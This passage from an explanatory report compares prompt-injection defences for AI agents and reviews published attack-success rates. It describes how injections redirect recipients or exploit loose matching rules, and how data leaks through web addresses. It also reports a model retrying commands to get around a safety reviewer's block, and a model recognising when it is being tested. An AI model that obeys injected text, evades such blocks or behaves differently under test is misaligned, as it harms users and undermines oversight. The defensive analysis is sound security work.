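| CapLite | 0 | 0% | 28.1% | 17.1k |

CaMeL was far more secure than the other three defences, but agents using it completed less than half as many harmless tasks as they did without it. They also used more than three times as many tokens, whereas MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls.

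Many of CaMeL's failures happened before any tool ran. IBM's Granite 4.2 8B returned no code in 68% of its runs. On a simple Slack task, Qwen3 1.7B made 30 model calls, mostly trying to repair its program, and never ran a tool. Of the 20 successful attacks on CaMeL, 17 were against one model, LFM2.5 2.6B.

Xu and colleagues explain the differences by what each defence has the model write. Some defences have it write permissions, which define what the agent may do. Permissions that are too broad fail open, meaning the agent keeps working with no visible fault until an injection exploits them. Other defences have the model write a program that specifies what the agent will do. A broken program fails closed, meaning the agent does nothing.

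Progent's policies often blocked too little or too much. They let 676 attacks through, but they also blocked 25 to 77% of the agent's attempts to write or send something during attacked runs, depending on the model. DRIFT looked perfect on four models only because those models did so little, completing less than 10% of user tasks under attack.

The explanation fits some cases better than others. A program can run and still be too permissive. In their tests of CaMeL, Garby and colleagues found such a plan, which had a branch for every tool. IPIGuard's agent fills in arguments after reading untrusted text, so an injection may be able to take over a planned payment even if the model drew a sensible graph.

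Larger models didn't reliably write better defences. Within the Qwen3 family, Progent's attack success rate rose from 3.0% with the smallest model to 14.2% with the largest. The larger models were more likely to follow injections, and the policies they wrote didn't block enough of them to offset this. CaMeL did improve with model size in Google's Gemma 4 family, where the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3%.

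The study does not cover frontier models, so its results may not carry over to them. Progent's 1.0% with GPT-4o suggests that a strong model can write much tighter policies. CaMeL reduces task completion even with models that aren't very small. Wen and colleagues measured a benign utility of 30.0% for GPT-4o mini with CaMeL, compared with 63.5% without a defence. But the comparable loss with multi-CaMeL, the version for teams of agents, shrinks as models improve.

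### Permissions taken from the request

In CapLite, ordinary code works out the permissions from the tool descriptions and the user's request. A tool counts as read-only if its name and description begin with verbs such as "get" or "search", and as a writing tool if either begins with a verb such as "send" or "pay". CapLite blocks any tool it can't classify. The code also identifies the arguments that determine whom or what a call affects, such as recipients, amounts and file identifiers. Each must exactly match a value in the request, so a request that mentions 100 doesn't authorise a payment of 1. The same rule covers web addresses, even when the agent is only reading a page.

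The model still plans, committing to a list of write calls based on the request alone and leaving blanks for anything it has to look up. It then gathers information with read-only tools and fills each blank from a list of candidate values that code has extracted from the results, so it never types a recipient or an amount itself. A separate step writes free text, such as the body of an email. Code checks the values again before each write call runs.

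Injected text therefore can't add a writing call or redirect one to a recipient the user didn't name, unless the user confirms it. It can still affect dates and times, the wording of messages, and the agent's final answer. Xu and colleagues excluded AgentDojo's 20 attacks on the final answer from the success rates because CapLite doesn't defend against them.

Xu and colleagues tried a looser rule than exact matching, which accepted a calendar event or file if its title matched a phrase in the request. A matching title doesn't show who created the record, so an attacker can exploit this rule by sending an invitation with the same title as a real event. They dropped the rule after that attack succeeded in 23 of 103 runs.

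This protection makes CapLite much less flexible, because its plans can't repeat a step for each item in a list or branch on what the agent finds. In tests on harmless tasks, 8 to 12% of its failures occurred because it asked for confirmation of values that weren't in the user's request and nobody was there to answer. Another 43% came from plans in which the write calls were wrong or missing.

When Xu and colleagues removed CapLite's permission check in tests on eight of the models, benign utility rose by only 5.6 points, and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. Most of CapLite's lost utility therefore has more to do with weak planning by small models than with the check.

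Better models also weaken the case for CapLite over CaMeL. Two of the Gemma 4 models wrote CaMeL programs fairly reliably, and with them CaMeL's completion rate for user tasks under attack was 12 to 14 percentage points higher than CapLite's. A company with a model that programs well would probably get more from CaMeL, if it can afford the extra tokens.

### Writing policies and answering questions

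Taking permissions from tool descriptions saves people from writing policies by hand, which is one of CaMeL's main burdens. Figures from Nikolaou and colleagues imply that, for AgentDojo's 74 tools, CaMeL needs a policy for each of the 28 that have side effects and rules for tagging the output of the other 46. A large company's agent might have many more tools, and the policies need updating whenever a tool or a sharing rule changes.

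Willison doubts that ordinary users can write these rules. After two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for managing permissions. He hopes for good defaults and a clear interface. Progent divides the work by letting an organisation, a developer and a user each add permanent rules, with priority in that order. A user can tighten the organisation's rules but can't override its bans.

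Even well-written policies sometimes block calls that the user wants, and the agent then has to ask the user for approval. Users can get into the habit of approving these requests without reading them, which researchers call confirmation fatigue. Careful people are vulnerable too, and Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Narisetty and colleagues add that the attacker can then target the user's judgement as well.

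But an agent without such a defence may have to ask for approval even more often. GitHub's programming assistant, for example, asks before almost any tool call that does more than read. The Microsoft researchers who built Prudentia argue that most comparisons are misleading because they test a defended agent that can never ask against an undefended one that acts freely, although in practice a cautious company would make the undefended agent ask before every consequential action.

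They therefore counted the approval requests in the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action made about 48 requests across the benchmark. Adding labels and policies cut this to 32. FIDES, which also hides untrusted data in variables, cut it to 19. The share of tasks completed without any requests rose from 24.3% for the ordinary agent to 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia.

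Prudentia's further gain came from better planning. FIDES checks its planner's actions against policies that the planner isn't given. Prudentia puts the policies in the tool descriptions, and its planner has to justify opening a variable and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. With o4-mini, this almost halved the number of requests compared with FIDES, from 36.8 to 19.2, but slightly fewer tasks were completed (73.2% against 75.7%). Some of the apparent burden of security therefore came from planners triggering restrictions they could have avoided.

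These counts assume that users approve every harmless call and refuse every injected one. They measure how often an agent must interrupt users, but not how carefully users would read the requests. The researchers leave the design of the approval messages to future work, even though an attacker may be able to influence what they display.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call separately, as it happens, but some rules concern the order of calls or something that must happen later. Nikolaou and colleagues give examples from a security operations centre, where staff investigate possible attacks on a company's computers. One rule requires the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. A policy that runs when the agent opens a ticket can't check whether the agent will do this. Another rule requires human approval before the agent cuts a computer off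 from the network. CaMeL could enforce this rule, but only after the agent had used tokens on a long investigation.

CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of possible steps, with a fork for each branch and loops that may repeat any number of times. A model checker, a program that searches every path through such a map, then tests the plan against rules written in temporal logic. The rule about tickets becomes

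AG(open ticket → AF(resolve or escalate)).

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "at some later point, whichever path the agent takes". If a path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path as a counterexample. CaMeLoT describes the counterexample to the privileged model, which rewrites the plan and tries again, up to a set limit.

CaMeLoT can also check where values come from. Under a rule that every recipient must be trusted, it would reject the errand for Bob before the agent opened the notes, because the plan takes Bob's address from those notes. A rewritten plan could pass only if it got the address from a trusted source, such as the user's contacts.

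The advance check covers 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. Most of the others depend on facts that are unknown until the plan runs, such as who can read a file at that moment, so CaMeL still has to enforce them. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the two systems on the 97 harmless user tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 tasks, the plan failed under both systems because it didn't do what the user wanted. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, allowing 42 plans and blocking 17.

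Even with nobody attacking the agent, CaMeL's policies blocked 26 of the 97 harmless tasks, including nine that CaMeLoT allowed. In a real product, many of these blocks would have become approval requests.

In the security-centre tests, the researchers wrote seven unsafe plans, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The comparison was deliberately one-sided, because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express. In four further tests, a model wrote the unsafe plans, in one case because a user in a hurry told it to skip the approval. CaMeLoT caught these too. No attacker was involved, so the method may be as useful against careless instructions as against injections.

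Someone has to write the temporal rules as well. CaMeLoT can draft some of them from the user's request by having a model choose from a fixed set of rule types, such as "this action must come before that one", which code then translates into logic. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the right required actions in 85 of the 97 tasks. The fixed set matters most for weaker models. When models wrote the logic directly, GPT-4.1 nano produced entirely valid rules for only 12 tasks, while Haiku did so for 96. Drafting rules this way means a model is again writing part of the agent's defence, but if it leaves out a rule, CaMeL's own policies still apply.

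### Letting the planner read a little

AgentSys, designed by Wen and colleagues, drops the fixed plan and lets its main agent choose each step as it goes. Before each tool call, the main agent lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A short-lived worker agent reads the full result and returns only those fields. The main agent never sees the rest, so an injected instruction elsewhere in the document can't enter its memory.

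Workers can also call tools. Before a worker changes or sends anything, a separate model that doesn't see the untrusted text compares the proposed call with the user's request. If that model rejects the call, another model removes instructions from the text, and the worker starts again.

Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with other defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Benign utility | Attack success rate | Total tokens |
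|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| Progent | 63.4% | 7.2% | 2.60 million |
| DRIFT | 58.5% | 1.3% | 2.37 million |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |

AgentSys completed about as many harmless tasks as the undefended agent and more than twice as many as CaMeL. Much of the protection came from the isolated workers. Without the checking and cleaning steps, the attack success rate was only 2.2%, although benign utility fell to 56.1%. Cleaning every result, even when a worker had proposed nothing suspicious, lowered the attack success rate to 0.2%, but it also removed information that tasks needed, and benign utility fell to 50.9%.

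This flexibility removes the guarantee. A text field can contain an instruction, for example after a person's name. The main agent accepts any reply in valid JSON, a standard data format, and doesn't strictly enforce the list of fields it asked for. When a language model repeatedly revised the attacks, their success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the Banking suite. These rates are still low, but the attacks were milder than the searches that broke MELON and Meta SecAlign.

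AgentSys also has no tags, and it doesn't check the main agent's own calls. In the errand for Bob, a worker would return the attacker's address as a valid email address, and the main agent would send the document there. If the user asks the agent to do what an email says, the instructions have to come back through the text fields, and the main agent has no record of who wrote them.

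## What deployed agents rely on

AgentSys gives up a firm guarantee so that its agent can adapt to what it reads, and most companies that sell agents have done the same. Their products read email, web pages and shared files, and choose each step as they go. The companies add several overlapping protections because they don't expect any single one to stop every attack.

### Protections in current products

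OpenAI trains its models to resist prompt injection. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes adversarial training with GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. OpenAI had already used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, and it keeps GPT-Red separate from its products so that outsiders can't use it. OpenAI doesn't rely on training alone. When it retrained the model behind its Atlas browser in December 2025, it also strengthened the safeguards around the model and, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon.

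OpenAI's agents also have a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI tested it on office tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. The policy reduced the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra, so it adds little once the model itself is careful. It also works only if the model follows it, whereas CaMeL and Progent enforce their approval rules in ordinary code.

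Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits the damage they can do. A second model, Auto-review, assesses certain commands before they run outside the sandbox and can block them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around such a block in 5% of test runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) describes a narrower check, Safe Url, which either shows the user what information is about to be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

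The other companies combine similar defences. Anthropic's Auto Mode scans incoming text and blocks risky actions, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists Microsoft's as hardened system prompts, spotlighting, a detection service called Prompt Shields, and FIDES, which tracks labels on data. In Google Chrome, a second model vets each action the browsing agent proposes. Chrome also restricts which websites the agent can read or act on during a task, and asks the user before sensitive steps such as payments.

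Anthropic's figures suggest that protections outside the model vary widely in how much they help. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that when Claude Opus 4.8 browsed the web, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. When the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports, attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The second test counts any success in 200 attempts, so a filter can stop most attempts and still fail the test.

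### Where plan isolation has been adopted

Nearly all of these protections rely on a model to judge the text or the action. In August 2026, the trade press still reported that no mainstream agent framework had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern. Fewer completed tasks, higher token use and the need to write policies by hand probably explain much of the reluctance.

It's unclear whether FIDES, whose policies run as ordinary code, is an exception. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft developed it, but not that Copilot or any other widely used product runs on it.

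Google uses part of the idea in Chrome and credits the two-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations. The model that vets actions receives a description of each action but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. But the planner it supervises does read the page, so an injection can still change the plan. The vetting model then has to detect that the new action doesn't fit the user's request, which is hard when the attacker has changed only a value, as in the errand for Bob.

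### The latest published scores

OpenAI's highest scores come from tests with its own attacker, GPT-Red, which attacked GPT-6 Astra both directly, as a user, and indirectly, through third-party content. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of the direct attacks and 99.79% of the indirect ones, averaged over queries. The failure rate for indirect attacks was therefore 0.21%, about an eighteenth of the 3.77% that TechRepublic reported for GPT-5.6 Sol in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

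Astra had been trained against the same kind of attacker, which probably makes it look more robust than it is. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack competitions, also tested both models, using 1,810 attacks from those competitions. It estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an improvement of only about threefold.

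News coverage reports that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, scored 99.99% and 97.13%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) credits the second figure to an analysis of OpenAI's card by the blog CellCog, and dates OpenAI's report to 7 October. OpenAI's change log shows that it added GPT-6 Sol to the card on 22 September. The card presents the indirect result as a chart, and OpenAI describes the improvement over GPT-5.6 as substantial. If 97.13% is the right reading, indirect attacks succeed against GPT-6 Sol more than 13 times as often as against Astra, and a company that chose the cheaper model for an agent would give up a lot of protection.

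Anthropic published its figures for Claude Opus 5 in July. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an attack success rate on Gray Swan's test of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's browser test, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with the company's safeguards on, while 3.7% of attacks succeeded without them. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

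The most recent results come from a tracker that Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. Gray Swan also runs private tests for AI companies, but it pays for the public ones itself and controls what it publishes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, closely followed by its Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's models. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%, although Nvidia had helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's other benchmarks.

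| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's attacker, direct | 99.99% of attacks resisted |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's attacker, indirect | 99.79% of attacks resisted |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | 8.5% attack success within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | 2.0% attack success within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, safeguards on | 0% attack success in 129 scenarios |
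| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | 2.3% attack success within 15 attempts |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's public tracker | 2.5% attack success within 15 attempts |

Newer models have already replaced some of these. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model is more careful in tests it recognises, its score will overstate how well it resists attacks in real use.

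### Why the scores can't be compared

The table is not a safe basis for ranking the models or for concluding that Claude Opus 5 is about four times as secure as GPT-6 Astra. On Gray Swan's attacks, with 15 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol has a rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The tester, the model and the number of attempts were the same, but the sets of attacks differed. That difference alone produced a seven-point gap, which is larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra.

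Most pairs of scores differ in more ways than this. OpenAI reports the share of attacks a model resists, while Anthropic usually reports the share that succeed, which is easy to correct for. Converting a rate per attempt into a rate per scenario is harder, because repeated attempts aren't independent. Scores also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% when attackers had 200 attempts.

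Companies also choose which settings to report. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks through connectors, which link the model to services such as email. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models score too highly for the results to be informative.

The term "prompt injection" can refer to different attacks. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports success rates from 7.89% to 88.30% across 15 models when the attacker could continue the conversation. The attacks seem to have been hostile prompts sent straight to the model, not instructions hidden in data, so a company worried about poisoned emails can learn little about its own risk from the results. But they show that models rank differently depending on the type of test. Amazon's Nova Micro, for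 example, was more vulnerable to single messages than to conversations, while most of the other models were more vulnerable to conversations.

Gray Swan's tracker removes some of these differences by giving every model the same test. This makes the ranking of models more trustworthy, but not the measured level of risk. Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% is for 15 attacks, whereas Kurakin and colleagues gave their attacking agents up to 320 attempts and broke 34% of their scenarios against the same model. Attackers are also improving. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that they now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

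### The lethal trifecta

Willison argues that because some injections will get through, developers should limit the damage by withholding permissions from the agent. He warns against combining what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an injection can make it find private data and send it to the attacker. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails, however persuasive the injection is.

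The errand for Bob has all three elements. The agent can read the user's files, other people can edit the meeting notes, and the agent sends email. The user could remove the second by keeping notes that nobody else can edit, or the third by letting the agent only draft the email and then sending it by hand. The user can't remove the first, because the task is to send a private document.

Outside communication is the hardest element to identify, because an agent with no email tool can still leak data through a web address or an image. A developer who disables the obvious tools may wrongly believe that the agent no longer has all three elements.

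Meta turned the idea into a working rule in October 2025. Under its Agents Rule of Two, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent's actions require human approval or another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files without leaking them.

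Willison welcomed Meta's rule but pointed out that an agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. An agent that reads comments from strangers and can edit a company's website can be tricked into defacing the site, even if it has no access to private data. The rule is a quick way to find dangerous designs, but a design that passes it isn't necessarily safe.

### Six restricted designs

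Beurer-Kellner and colleagues go into more detail, describing six patterns for agents that read untrusted text. Three are already familiar: planning before reading, the two-model design, and writing a program in advance, as CaMeL does.

| Pattern | How it works | Example of what it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A support agent can look up an order, but can't read a note on the order and issue a refund |
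| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | An agent asked to summarise a web page can't send an email because the page tells it to |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a tightly limited answer, which the system then combines with the others | One job applicant's CV can't change the assessment of another's |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the data, and the model with tools handles only variable names | The planner can't read a complaint and judge for itself how to respond |
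| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading any data, and the program calls the tools | An agent can't invent a new step for a problem that it discovers halfway through |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | A customer who asks for a car quote can't slip in an order for a discount |

The last pattern protects the company from its own user, while the others are mainly useful against text from third parties. None of the patterns ensures that untrusted text is true. Map-reduce stops an applicant's hidden instruction from spreading to other CVs, but the instruction may still get that applicant's own CV approved, because the model reading it can return a false "yes".

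The table also shows how much each design gives up. A support agent that can't read the note on an order may be useless to a customer if the note explains their problem. Developers can combine patterns or use a different one for each task, but they have to know the tasks in advance, which is hard when they are building a general-purpose assistant.

### Agents that need all three

Much of what people want from assistants requires the trifecta's dangerous combination of capabilities. To arrange a meeting with a stranger, for example, an agent must read the stranger's email, check the user's calendar and reply. If the user has to approve every reply, the agent stays within the Rule of Two, but the user does much of the work and may soon stop reading the approval requests.

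The market is moving toward agents that run continuously, such as OpenAI's dots, which launched on 29 September 2026 and run on GPT-6 Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, uses the services its owner has connected, and follows up on work by email, text message and Slack. An agent like this can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world for as long as it runs.

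OpenAI argues that testing can show the remaining risk is acceptable. In the first of two automated tests, a version of GPT-Red wrote malicious emails and mixed them with harmless ones. Across 100 runs, each with 166 attacks among 500 emails, OpenAI recorded no successes in 16,600 attacks. In the second test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email based on the agent's responses. It had information about the confirmation policy and the agent's tools, but all 2,638 attempts failed.

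These are strong results, especially the second, because the attacker could adapt. But the 100 attack chains averaged only about 26 attempts each, and Astra's training had used the same method of generating attacks. Human testers, working separately, got further and found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the policy in response. It launched the product while still working on known vulnerabilities, reasoning that most attacks needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several services.

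That is a defensible judgement for someone whose agent handles newsletters and restaurant bookings. It is harder to defend for a company whose agent can reach its customer records, because an attacker has more reason to do the preparation. The same agent can have different permissions in the two cases. The company might let it read outside email in one session and customer records in another, although the agent then couldn't do any task that needs both.

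### Evidence from real products

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025. According to Cross, an attacker could send an email containing hidden text, and Copilot would leak confidential information after processing it. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. The flaw is a clear example of the trifecta in a widely used business product, because Copilot had access to the company's data, took in email from outsiders and could send information out.

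Cross also describes two flaws that Microsoft disclosed in May 2026 in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. An injection could exploit how the framework turned the model's output into tool calls and make an agent run unauthorised code. A score for the model alone wouldn't reveal such flaws, because they lie in the software around it.

These cases prove that attacks on real products are possible, but they can't show how often attacks succeed, because nobody publishes the injections that agents ignored. Successful attacks may also go unreported. A user whose agent quietly forwarded a document may never find out, and a company that does find out may have reasons not to announce it.

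Google's 2026 study of injections on public web pages examines text that people have actually planted. But finding an injection on a page doesn't show that any agent read it, obeyed it, or had the permissions to do harm. The study also misses the emails, shared files and calendar invitations that an attacker would use to reach a particular person. To estimate a real success rate, researchers would need to know how many injections agents encounter and how many take effect. Much of that information would have to come from the private logs of the companies that run the agents.
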